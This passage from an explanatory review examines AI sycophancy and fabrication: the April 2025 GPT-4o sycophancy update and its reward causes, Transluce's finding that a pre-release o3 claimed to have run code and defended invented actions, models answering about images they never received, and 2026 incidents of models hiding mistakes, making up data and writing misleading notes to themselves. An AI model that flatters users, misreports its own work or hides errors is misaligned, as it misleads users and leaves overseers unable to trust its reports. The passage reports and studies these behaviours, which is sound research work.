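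This split is consistent with Parikh's study, in which the newest models resisted leading questions but not plainly stated preferences. It also means that the earlier results from small open models apply only partly to the largest current models, which seem to have become better at keeping a correct answer when a user objects but may have become less reliable at judging the user's own work.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research repositories. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, reaching a conservatively estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone. They were most common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction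 of them.

This record and the near-zero test results can both be right. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the researchers used older models, and many probably used free or cheap ones. Heavy use can also produce many errors even at a low error rate. If researchers obtained 100 million references a year from models and one in a thousand were invented, the result would be 100,000 fake citations. A fall in the rate may therefore leave the number of errors unchanged if use grows as quickly.

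According to Voss, a public tracker listed 1,598 court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court fined two lawyers more than $110,000 over filings with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The tracker counts only detected cases, and its total rises when more lawyers use AI or judges check citations more closely, so the increase is weak evidence that any model became worse.

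### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

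The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several rewards already used in training. OpenAI considered the new reward useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the increase in sycophancy.

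A hypothetical example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before training. The main reward scores a correction half a point above an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer one point above the correction. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with an optimisation strength of 5, training on the main reward alone would reduce the model's agreement rate to about 3%. If the developer instead averages the two rewards, the agreeing answer scores a quarter of a point above the correction, and the same amount of training would raise the rate to about 60%.

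User ratings make such a shift more likely because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspected that this arrangement produces more sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the measurements it did have were positive. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether people liked the answers in the short term.

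The incident is the best-documented case of user approval making a deployed model worse, but the cause is less certain than many accounts suggest. Губайловский, for instance, attributes it to too much reliance on momentary likes and dislikes, which matches OpenAI's first, shorter explanation. In its second explanation, OpenAI listed the ratings as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish a version of the update trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Most of the reported examples concerned flattery and emotional support, and OpenAI gave no figures on whether the update made ordinary factual errors more common.

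According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI later scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. This method resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, applied at full scale. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers from gpt-5-main were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. Because the comparison is between two different models, some of the reduction may have other causes.

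### Actions that o3 had not taken

A model can also fabricate an account of its own work. Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research group Transluce tested an early version (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The model had no tools in these tests and could not run code, but it often claimed to have run code and defended the claim when users questioned it.

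In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number and described the tests it said it had used to confirm that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model said it had made a copying mistake and could no longer recover the real prime. In another conversation, the model claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

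Transluce found such claims more often in OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The usual causes of fabrication, such as pretraining and raters who cannot check the work, apply to both groups, so Transluce suggested several others that could explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can teach a model to produce an answer even when it cannot solve the problem. Experiments by Shi and colleagues with mathematics problems support this claim.

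Errors may also come from a mismatch between training and use. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may continue to write as if it had one after the tool is removed. Generating a program's output without running it might also help the model reach a correct answer in training, in which case the reward would encourage the habit.

Transluce's most distinctive suggestion is that the model may invent explanations because it can no longer read its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's system removes before the user's next message. If the user then asks "How did you get that number?", the model can admit this or make up a plausible method, and training based only on final answers gives it little practice in admitting it. This would explain why the model's stories became more elaborate under questioning, but not a false claim in the first answer, when the reasoning is still available.

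Transluce had no access to OpenAI's training and presented these causes as hypotheses. An experiment could test the last one fairly directly by leaving the earlier reasoning in place and checking whether the model invents explanations less often.

Hetzscholdt (2026), *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites a test in which OpenAI deleted the images from questions about images. The o3 model answered 86.7% of these questions as if it had seen the images. OpenAI reported a rate of 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

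Of the public information about commercial models, this comes closest to the controlled experiments on rewarding "I don't know". The reward targeted a specific kind of fabrication, which became much rarer but did not disappear. Because the test closely resembles the training, the model may do less well when a failure is harder to notice than a missing image, such as when a file uploads only in part or a search returns the wrong document.

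OpenAI has continued to test for this. The October 2026 update to its safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections called "Broken Search Tool" and "Blocker Deception" alongside the one on hallucinations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again covers blocker deception.

The behaviour also persists outside such tests. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. One model invented a citation, according to *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026). Another, which OpenAI had not released, wrote misleading instructions to itself in 27 cases during training. On long tasks, a model summarises its progress so it can continue from the summary later, and in these cases the summaries contained text that worked like an attack on the model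 reading them.

The six incidents show that the behaviour has persisted more than a year after o3, across several generations of models and despite a training method aimed at it. Because they were selected, they cannot show how common it is. OpenAI published them under a new policy of reporting such cases quickly, whether or not it has explained or fixed the cause.
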